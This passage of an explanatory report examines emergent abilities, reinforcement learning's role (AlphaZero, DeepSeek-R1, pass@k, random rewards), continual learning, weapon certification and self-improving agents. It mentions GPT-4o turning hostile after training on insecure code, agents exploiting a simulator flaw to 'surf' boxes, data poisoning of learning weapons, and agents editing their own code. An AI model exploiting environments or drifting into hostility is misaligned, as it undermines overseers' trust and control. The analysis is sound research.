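*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden changes during training. Several continuous statistics, including measures of word length and vocabulary, shifted within the same narrow period, but the ordinary loss curve showed nothing unusual. These results describe changes during training in one small kind of model, so they don't directly show what happens as models get larger.

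The Pythia results connect training time and model size better, because larger models made the same gains earlier and more often. But all of those models had fewer than a billion weights, and the skills were elementary. A task like finding a software flaw probably needs many skills. The ability could grow gradually as the model learns these skills at different times, or it could appear suddenly if the model needs all of them before it can find anything.

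### A simpler description inside the network

Krakauer and colleagues would need more than these curves to call an ability emergent. They look for a new and simpler description of what happens inside the network, and their definition doesn't require the change to be abrupt.

They also argue that a jump in scores proves little. An internal program may work only once training supplies its last part, so its performance rises sharply at that point, just as an engineered machine starts to work when someone fits the final component. They doubt the usual comparison with water freezing because temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines its weights with a huge body of text whose parts depend on one another.

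Krakauer and colleagues use "knowledge-out" for the kind of emergence that Theodore Kim described in physics, where simple laws produce complex behaviour. They call any emergence in brains, economies and language models "knowledge-in", because these systems take in a great deal of structure from their surroundings. Unlike Kim, they accept that language models might have emergent abilities, but they want evidence from inside the network, because training could have built in the behaviour piece by piece without producing any simpler organisation.

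One of the possible examples of emergence that Krakauer and colleagues discuss involves no change in network size. Researchers trained a transformer on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which compactly summarizes a long list of moves. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious because they see only weak evidence that the network relied on this representation, and a later study described it as a large "bag of heuristics".

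The copying skill in Pythia is another plausible candidate. The rule "find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed" is much shorter than a list of weights, and the patching experiment showed that the attention patterns affect the answer. But this rule explains only one small skill, and less completely than the circles explain the modular addition network.

This definition is useful to scientists who want to understand a network, but less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because a model can do something dangerous whether or not its inner workings have a simple description.

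### What each claim means for a forecast

Whether an ability appeared suddenly, whether anyone expected it and whether anyone programmed it are separate questions. A handwritten calculator program with one line missing may get every sum wrong until a programmer adds the line, and then get every sum right. That change is sudden, but the ability is programmed. GPT-4o unexpectedly became hostile after training on insecure code, but the surprise didn't depend on the network reaching a certain size. Pretraining loss falls gradually and predictably as networks grow, although nobody writes the rules a network uses to predict text.

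If an ability has a threshold, failure in small models is weak evidence that a larger one will fail. Given one example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM with the same general design, and the version with 540 billion weights beat chance. Forecasters can reduce the risk of wrongly ruling out an ability in larger models by using continuous scores, larger tests and fine-tuned small models.

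If chance also affects whether a model gains an ability, the forecaster should train several small models with different random seeds and estimate how often they succeed, which makes the forecast a probability. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once may have a 70 per cent chance of getting an ability and still not get it. That one failure wouldn't prove that the forecast was wrong or that the model was too small.

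Whether an ability surprises researchers depends on what they already knew and tested. An ability can grow steadily for years and still surprise them if nobody measured it. Researchers can reduce such surprises by testing for more abilities, earlier in training and with better prompts. PaLM's translation scores improved when researchers changed the labels in the prompt. If testers try a better prompt only on a newer model, they can mistake the prompt's effect for a new ability.

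An ability that nobody programmed can still be predictable, but forecasts have to be based on measurements instead of the code. Most of these measurements concern pretraining, while some abilities first appear after reinforcement learning, which doesn't change the number of weights.

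## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out existing ones

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts instead of existing text, so the model could in principle find methods that nobody has written down. AI companies spend heavily on tasks for this kind of training, but researchers disagree about whether it creates new abilities or mostly makes a model use what it learned in pretraining more often.

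### Chess without human games

The clearest case of learning without human examples is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it worked. A network takes in a board position and produces a probability p for each possible move, along with an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, a search procedure runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it hasn't yet tried much. The share of simulations that start with a given move is called π. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the weights to lower this loss:

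loss = (z − v)² − (sum over moves of π × log p) + (a small penalty on large weights)

The first term teaches the network to predict who will win. The second teaches it to suggest, without looking ahead, the moves that the search explored most. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.1 but the search used 40 per cent of its simulations on it, training pushes the probability towards 0.4. The improved network then guides the next search.

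AlphaZero's weights started at random values, so its first games were close to random play. After four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games, it had overtaken Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016. The fully trained version, which had played 44 million games against itself, won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, which scored positions using features that people had written and tuned, such as the safety of the king.

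During training, AlphaZero came to play each of the 12 chess openings most popular with human players. It could not have copied them from human games, because it trained only on games it played against itself.

### What DeepMind built in

Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero learned "tabula rasa", from a blank slate, with no knowledge of the games except their rules. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus says he thinks this is overstated. He treats any thinker's abilities as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. DeepMind's programmers wrote the search procedure, the rules and the layout of the board into AlphaZero and its predecessors. They also chose convolutional layers, which suit Go because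 the same pattern of stones can appear anywhere on the board.

Silver and colleagues list most of these things themselves. AlphaZero used the rules to work out the position after each simulated move, recognise the end of a game and score it. One of Marcus's examples applies only to the earlier AlphaGo Zero, which used the fact that rotating the board doesn't change the value of a Go position.

Marcus contrasts these programs with an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games, which had only the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, without rules or search. He suspects that it would have failed at Go, and infers that the built-in structure accounts for part of the later programs' strength. That is plausible, although he had no test result to support it. DeepMind's later MuZero reached a similar standard using a learned model instead of the rules in its search, but people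 still wrote the search.

Programming in the rules of chess doesn't supply the skill to play it well, because the rules determine the best move in every position but nobody can calculate it. AlphaZero played almost at random in its first games, even though it already had the same rules and search that it used later. Training gave it judgement about positions and moves. That judgement was narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that the same design learned chess, shogi and Go, but that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

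### Surfing on boxes

DeepMind intended AlphaZero to play chess well, but a training environment can also lead to tactics that its designers never considered. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. Neither team was directly rewarded for using the boxes or ramps.

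At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to move ramps up to the forts and jump in. The hiders soon responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before the seekers could move.

The researchers expected this to be the end. But after a total of 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. This worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground, so an agent on top of a box could move it by holding on to it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their fort.

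Nobody planned box surfing, but it was possible only because the simulator's code let agents push themselves even when they were off the ground. The other tactics also depended on the environment. When the researchers varied the layout less from game to game, the agents went through fewer stages. Baker and colleagues doubt that more training would produce a seventh stage, because the environment allows a limited number of strategies. The skills carried over to other tasks only modestly. In five tests with the same kinds of objects, agents trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than agents trained from scratch on three.

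### Rewards without demonstrations

AlphaZero and the hide-and-seek agents could start with random weights because even random play gives a result to learn from. A language model with random weights would have to produce a correct solution, perhaps thousands of tokens long, by chance before it received any reward. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model, which makes it much harder to tell what the rewards contribute.

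*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-known attempt to train a model without human demonstrations after pretraining. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using reinforcement learning on questions in mathematics, coding and logic, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another, equally weighted, for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format, but it did not score the reasoning itself.

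The training method, called GRPO, compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all follow the format, so that only correctness matters. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

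On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose during training from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The model also began to write much longer answers in which it checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point its use of the word "wait" increased suddenly, and an intermediate version stopped partway through some algebra and wrote of an "aha moment". The report presents this as reasoning that the model developed by itself when given the right incentives.

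Two details of the training complicate that account. The researchers prompted the model to reason before answering, so this habit did not come entirely from reinforcement learning. And one marked jump in answer length and accuracy came at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

### Where "wait" came from

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that became R1-Zero through reinforcement learning. They gave it 500 mathematics questions with R1-Zero's prompt, and it already wrote phrases like "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but the answers containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

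Liu and colleagues also found a fault in GRPO that may explain part of the growth in answer length. GRPO divided the effect of each answer by its number of tokens. It therefore penalized each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer only a tenth as much as each token in a 100-token wrong answer, so training did less to prevent long wrong answers. Removing this division kept wrong answers from growing steadily longer, without hurting reasoning scores.

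*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks models' use of the word "wait" across several stages and branches of training, and concludes that reasoning models mostly inherit the habit from before reinforcement learning. It also cites a 2026 report that self-checking appears during reinforcement learning in a model with about a trillion weights. That report doesn't give the base model's rate of using the word, so it can't rule out inheritance.

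The reflective style therefore seems to have existed before reinforcement learning, and rewards made it more common. A few reflective words cannot account for the larger change, a rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME.

### Two hundred and fifty-six tries

A model that gets a problem right on its first try after training, and got it wrong before, may still have been able to solve it occasionally. Researchers check for this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is right. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, then

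pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2 per cent of tries (its pass@1) has a probability of 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99 per cent, of solving it at least once in 256 tries (its pass@256). If training raises pass@1 to 60 per cent, pass@256 hardly changes. A gain in pass@1 alone could therefore mean that training made an existing solution more frequent, while a gain in pass@256 would suggest that the model can now reach solutions it almost never found before.

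Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to several families of models in mathematics, coding and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 olympiad-level problems it had not been trained on.

| Training steps | Solved in one try | Solved within 256 tries |
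|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's score on a single try, but with many tries the model solved fewer of the problems than before. Rewards reinforce the methods that usually work, which can make the model less likely to try a rare method that an unusual problem needs. If the success rate on such a problem falls from 2 per cent to 0.05 per cent, the chance of solving it within 256 tries drops from 99 to 12 per cent.

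On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once and a version trained with rewards solved 19, all of them among the 23. Results in coding were similar, although in one batch of problems the trained model solved one that the base model never did. Some training algorithms avoid the decline. Of the six that Yue and colleagues compared on the olympiad problems, three raised pass@256 above the base model's, each by less than a point.

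With enough tries, a model can also be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer within 1,024 tries about 64 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, excluding AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for five of the six hard problems they could judge. The sample is small, but the coding results support the finding, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

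Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on the written solutions of a stronger one, raised scores however many tries the model was given. So the small models could learn more, but they needed a source of solutions different from those they already produced. Reinforcement learning cannot reward such solutions if the model never produces them.

### Is one success in fifty an ability?

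This report defines an ability as something a network can do reliably under stated conditions. A base model that solves a problem once in 50 tries meets that definition only if the conditions include many tries and some way to pick out the right answer. Those conditions are realistic for software with good tests, but a user with 256 answers to a legal question or a medical diagnosis, and no way to check them, has gained very little. Reinforcement learning can therefore give a model an ability, in the ordinary sense of the word, even when it adds no new method.

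Creating abilities becomes harder to distinguish from bringing out existing ones as tasks get longer, because each step adds another chance of error, as each token did in the ten-token answers. If mistakes are independent, raising the success rate per step from 80 to 99 per cent on a 100-step task raises the chance of finishing without a mistake from about one in 5 billion to 37 per cent. The base model could already do each step most of the time, but no practical number of tries would have produced a complete solution. The improvement would count as a new ability under pass@256, although only the reliability of old ones had changed.

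### Rewards decided by a coin toss

If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens existing habits, some models might improve even when the reward carries no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes such a case, reported by Shao and colleagues in 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. But Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

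Some of the gain may come from the format of the answers. Liu and colleagues found that, before any reward training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0 per cent on MATH-500 when given only the question, 50.6 per cent with Qwen's usual prompt and zero with the R1-Zero prompt. Those differences are as large as the effects that researchers attribute to rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a similar warning about experiments on random rewards, because one of them left out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box.

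The model may also have memorized test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test made of problems the model had not seen in training, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards cause the model to retrieve memorized answers instead of working them out.

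Shao and colleagues pointed to a side effect of the training algorithm, which limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old value. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which is impossible, so only the lower limit of 0.72 takes effect. Random rewards raise and lower the token's probability equally often, but the limit restricts only the decreases, so the probability drifts upward. A token with a probability of 0.1 can reach both limits, 0.08 and 0.12, so it has no comparable drift. The model would then do more of what it already did most often, which for Qwen's mathematics models includes reasoning in the form of computer code. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to matter. They have also seen gains in models outside the Qwen family, and think the strength of the starting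 model is more important.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure what a model can already do. Two versions of OLMo 2 were trained on the same answers with the same coin-toss rewards but changed by different amounts, which must be due to what they had learned before. In a further test, strings of random tokens replaced the questions. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so even an instruction without a real problem can elicit behaviour that random updates then strengthen.

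An improvement after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the rewards. Before claiming that it did, an experimenter should repeat the training with random rewards, try a second family of models, and use a test written after the models' training data cutoff.

### Joining two skills

Some of the better evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that combine known skills. A model may be able to reverse a word and to double each letter, but be unable to do both in sequence to turn "cat" into "ttaacc". Yuan and colleagues studied similar combinations in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* and found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

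*Composition-RL* (2026) tests the idea on mathematics by chaining problems, so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. Models trained on chains of two did much better on chains of three than models trained on single problems. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69 per cent instead of 40, and one with 30 billion scored 78 instead of 58. The training included no chains of three, so the models had learned something more general than the chains they practised.

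Training a model on separate skills is often not enough to teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that became good at pairs of mathematical skills, often scoring above 69 per cent on each, yet failed almost every time a problem required both. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills might not be enough for the combined tasks. What people choose to reward therefore strongly influences whether a model learns to combine skills.

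Researchers also disagree about whether a model must have seen some combinations of skills before training with rewards begins. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned from worked examples, then trained with rewards on chains of three to five arithmetic problems. If the worked examples included chains of two, training with rewards extended the skill to the longer chains. If they included only single problems, it brought no improvement, even though the models had all the separate skills. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan's result. One possible reason for the difference is that only some of the starting models occasionally chained two skills by chance. Under the GRPO formula, a model that never does so gets no signal to learn from.

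Combining skills can also mean arranging them in a new way. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7, a player can make 28 as (2 + 5) × (7 − 3), which has two independent halves, or as 7 × (5 − (3 − 2)), where each step needs the result of the one inside it. Models trained only with rewards solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used arrangements that had not appeared in training. They learned the balanced arrangements first and remained unreliable on those nested to the right, like the second example. A pass@k score would not have revealed this pattern, because it measures whether a model solves a puzzle but not how.

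### Longer training and harder problems

In their own training runs, Yue and colleagues stopped after 450 steps, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could take a model beyond what its base model can do. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) say in *ProRL* that it can, and report that prolonged reinforcement learning uncovered strategies the base model could not reach even with extensive sampling.

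*Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives more detail on a model with 1.5 billion weights that had this kind of prolonged training. The model improved on its predecessor in competitive programming and did well on simple algebra and arithmetic, where the predecessor had often failed. But many of those failures came from badly formatted answers, and format is easy to learn. On harder kinds of puzzles and games, the model often made no meaningful progress. The predecessor had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison doesn't show what prolonged reinforcement learning would add to a model that had only been pretrained.

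*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 with Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The researchers used repeated sampling to find problems that a model could barely solve or not solve at all. They then gave the model guidance from a teacher on those problems and used rewards to consolidate what it learned. The models exceeded their earlier limits, but the new reasoning patterns came from the teacher. This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that distillation can add reasoning patterns that rewards alone do not.

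Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial base model knows exactly what its pretraining covered. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this problem by using artificial reasoning tasks and models whose entire training the researchers controlled. Reinforcement learning expanded what the models could solve within 128 tries only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the rewarded tasks were at the edge of the models' abilities. Skills carried over to a different kind of setting only if the models had seen at least a little of that setting in pretraining. With the same total computation, models given a mid-training stage before reinforcement learning did 10.8 per cent better on the hardest unfamiliar tasks than models given reinforcement learning alone.

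GRPO compares a model's answers to the same problem, so it needs problems at the edge of the model's ability, where some answers are right and others are wrong. If a model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 28 per cent chance of containing at least one success, so the model can regularly learn from that problem. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the problem would have to come up about 6,000 times, on average, before a group contained a correct answer. If it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, all 16 answers are usually right, and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

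A short run of training on problems that the base model already solves occasionally will mostly make the model solve them more often, as Yue and colleagues found. But a problem that it once solved one time in 100,000 may come within reach after it has mastered easier ones, and over a long run with steadily harder tasks it could arrive at solutions that the base model would never have produced. Self-play gave AlphaZero this progression automatically, because it always played an opponent of its own strength. For a language model, someone usually has to put the tasks in a workable order, unless the system can set them for itself, which the next section considers.

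## Whether systems go on acquiring abilities by themselves

When people say that AI develops by itself, they may mean that a system sets its own tasks, that a product gets better at a job while doing it, that its weights keep changing after release, or that AI models now do some of the research that produces the next models. These processes store their results in different places, so an operator who wants to detect or undo a change has to know which process caused it.

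| Process | What changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting during a task | Notes, conversation, tools | Delete the notes or remove the tools |
| Continual learning | The weights of a system in use | Restore an earlier copy of the weights |
| Setting its own training tasks | The weights, during training | Restore an earlier copy of the weights |
| Editing its own code | The software around the model | Restore the earlier software |
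| AI doing AI research | A later model | Go back to the older model |

### Getting better with the same weights

The Game of 24 is a puzzle in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 works. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave GPT-4o a series of these puzzles and let it keep a file of notes from one puzzle to the next. It solved about 10 per cent of them without notes and 99 per cent with notes. It had written a short Python program that searches for a solution, saved it in its notes and reused it on later puzzles.

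GPT-4o's weights did not change. If an ability is something a network can do reliably under stated conditions, then the notes are one of those conditions, and deleting the file that holds them removes the ability. The model could already write Python, so the notes mainly saved it from having to find the right approach again for every puzzle. Smaller models gained much less, probably because they wrote fewer useful notes.

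GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games are a more recent example, and its two scores show how much performance can depend on what the software lets a model carry forward. Many current products adapt in this way, which can look a lot like learning to users. However, a model that saves a wrong conclusion may rely on it in every later task, and an outsider who can write to the notes can influence the model without changing its training.

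### Changing the weights of a system in use

Continual learning is riskier, mainly because training on a new task can damage an ability the system already has. The neuron that learned AND had final weights of (−2, 2, 1). Suppose someone puts it into service with the training rule still running, and it starts to receive rows from the OR table. Row 01 gives a sum of −1 and an output of 0, but OR requires 1, so the rule changes the weights to (−1, 2, 2). After this single correction, the neuron gets every row of OR right but half of the AND table wrong, because it outputs 1 for rows 01 and 10, where AND requires 0.

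AND and OR contradict each other, so this neuron could not have kept both. The tasks a large network learns usually don't conflict so directly, but they share weights, so training on a new task can still worsen performance on an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Developers have other reasons to keep the weights fixed. Training takes several times as much memory as running the same network. One set of weights may serve millions of people, so if a system learned from its users, it could reveal one user's private information to another, or a determined group of users could teach it something harmful. And if the weights changed after release, the tests that the company ran beforehand might no longer describe the system accurately.

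Most deployed language models don't learn from their conversations. Their developers may collect the conversations and use them later to train a new version, which they can test before anyone uses it. For some products this cycle is much shorter. Advertising and recommendation systems have updated on fresh data for years. The company behind the code editor Cursor reported in September 2025 that it was releasing new versions of its autocomplete model several times a day, trained on which suggestions programmers had accepted. Releasing a version and collecting data on it took up to two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. These are the company's own figures, and they concern a narrow task in which users give a clear signal of success. Cursor's engineers also designed the reward used in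 training.

Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues studied a more general method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model read a passage, wrote study notes about it, trained on those notes, and then answered questions without seeing the passage. The researchers rewarded it for notes that led to better answers. The model answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly after training directly on the passages, and 47.0 per cent after training on its own notes. But when it studied one passage after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones. The experiment shows that a language model can help to update its own weights, although people supplied both the passages and the questions used to judge the notes.

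### Certifying a weapon that learns

The forgetting that is a nuisance in a code editor could be fatal in a weapon. Ayeza Areej, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, considers this problem in *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a September 2026 article in Homeland Security News Wire. The site credits the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that appears to be the original publisher.

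Areej writes that most AI systems are static, meaning that they learn from a fixed set of data and then stop. Developers can test such a system in known scenarios, measure how well it does and find its weaknesses before commanders decide whether to rely on it. Certification establishes that a system met certain requirements, under specified conditions, at one point in time. If the system goes on learning in combat, it may no longer be the version that was certified. An enemy can also use camouflage, decoys and electronic warfare to distort the data it learns from. If a weapon learns from a decoy, the decoy could affect its later missions as well as the one in which the enemy used it.

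The argument is sound, but Areej doesn't claim that anyone has used the kind of weapon it describes. The article's two cases come from the war in Ukraine. In one, a Ukrainian drone developer said that ten drones lost their communications link and then used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. In the other, a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator. Both cases show machines choosing targets without an operator, which a network with fixed weights can do. Areej acknowledges that neither is a case of AI adapting to battlefield data.

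A static weapon can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, as in Allen's desert example. But a weapon that keeps learning may change even when the conditions stay the same, so a commander can't count on it to repeat what it did in the last test.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't forbid these weapons from learning in the field, but it sets conditions on any change.

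Before a weapon enters service, its developers must test it realistically, and the tests must include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". After the first operational tests, the military must collect data from the system and check that any further changes have not weakened critical safety features. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests for each new or revised operating state, which the directive defines as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". Changes to how the system moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the policy gives machine learning as an example of something that could change a system's operating state and so require more testing.

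Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The directive doesn't specify how large a change in the weights would require new reviews. One small update probably wouldn't, but many small updates might add up to a different weapon without any one prompting a review.

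Together, these rules make learning during a mission impractical for the weapons they cover, because each lasting change could require new tests. They suit a slower cycle much better, in which the weapon records data, engineers retrain the network at a base, and testers examine the new version before it flies. The directive also requires tests to confirm that the algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". It uses "reprogrammed" loosely, since reprogramming a neural network would normally mean training it further rather than writing new rules by hand.

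The Department of Defense directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so a language model that only advises a commander would seem to fall outside it. Several kinds of defensive weapon need no senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need.

The text may also change, because a memorandum President Trump issued in June 2026 ordered an update to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* gives a 90-day deadline, which ended in early September, and reports that a further review is required every year. The memorandum also calls for contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially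 modify" an AI system that national security agencies rely on. Such clauses would restrict an AI company's ability to change a model's weights while the military is using it.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a separate memo of 28 September, on weapons against drones, bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If a network had learned something new, someone would have to decide whether the change was material, and they probably couldn't do that without testing the network.

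### Do military networks keep evolving?

Defence writers who describe AI as constantly evolving are often right about the products, since companies keep releasing new versions. They can also be right about a system that keeps notes, or whose operators keep connecting it to new tools and data. None of this means that a deployed system's weights are changing, and the certification problem that Areej describes arises fully only if the weights change.

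Most of the autonomous weapons that armed forces have used so far don't go on acquiring abilities by themselves. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. He described many of them as "essentially deterministic, good old-fashioned AI". One is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can automatically shoot at incoming missiles when there are too many for its operator to handle. People wrote its rules, and it doesn't acquire new ones in use.

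A weapon with the historical causation Giordano describes would be different, but he presents it as a future possibility, writing that such a system "would continuously modify" its parameters.

### A model that writes its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues tried to give a language model a steady supply of suitable challenges, like the one AlphaZero got from self-play. The same model invented programming exercises and solved them. Each exercise consisted of a short Python program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. For example, the program might sort a list and drop the first item, turning 3, 1, 2 into 2, 3. The model might have to work out the output, find an input that produces that output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

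A Python interpreter checked that each exercise ran properly and that the answers were right. When solving, the model earned a reward for a correct answer. When inventing, it earned a reward that depended on how often its own attempts at the exercise succeeded:

reward for an exercise = 1 − (share of attempts that succeed), or 0 if none succeed

If two of eight attempts succeed, the exercise scores 0.75. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, it scores zero. The formula therefore gives the highest scores to exercises that are hard for the model but still possible, which are the ones reinforcement learning can use.

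The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a pretrained model with 7 billion weights, and used no exercises or solutions written by people. Its average score on coding tests rose from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent, and its average in mathematics rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on small programs. Larger models improved more. The average gain across both subjects was 5.7 points for a version with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

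The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle applies only to the reinforcement learning. The model had already been pretrained on a vast amount of code and mathematics that people wrote or selected. A Llama model trained with the same method gained only 3.2 points. Qwen models have also improved at mathematics when trained with rewards that carried no information, so part of the large gain in mathematics may have come from drawing out abilities the model already had from pretraining. Repeated sampling from the original model would help show how large that part is.

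People also chose the three kinds of exercise, the reward formula and the programming language, and supplied a first example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Within those limits the model picked its own tasks, and nobody could have listed them in advance. The interpreter matters most, because it checks whether the model's answers are right. Someone who wanted a model to teach itself diplomacy this way would have no comparable way to check its answers.

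### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the harness around a language model. Its name refers to an older proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

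Their system began with one simple coding agent, which could run commands and edit files. In each round, the system took an agent from its archive, gave a language model a record of some tasks the agent had failed, and had the model propose a change to the agent's code. The agent then made that change to its own code, producing a new version. If the new version still worked, the system tested it on a set of programming tasks and added it to the archive. The system chose high-scoring agents more often as starting points, but it could also choose weaker ones, because an unpromising version sometimes leads to a good one later.

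After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of real software problems from a test called SWE-bench, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The kinds of changes would be familiar to a human engineer. Later agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a short passage instead of a whole file, and they made several attempts at a problem and picked the best. Many of these improvements also helped when the researchers connected the agent to a different language model.

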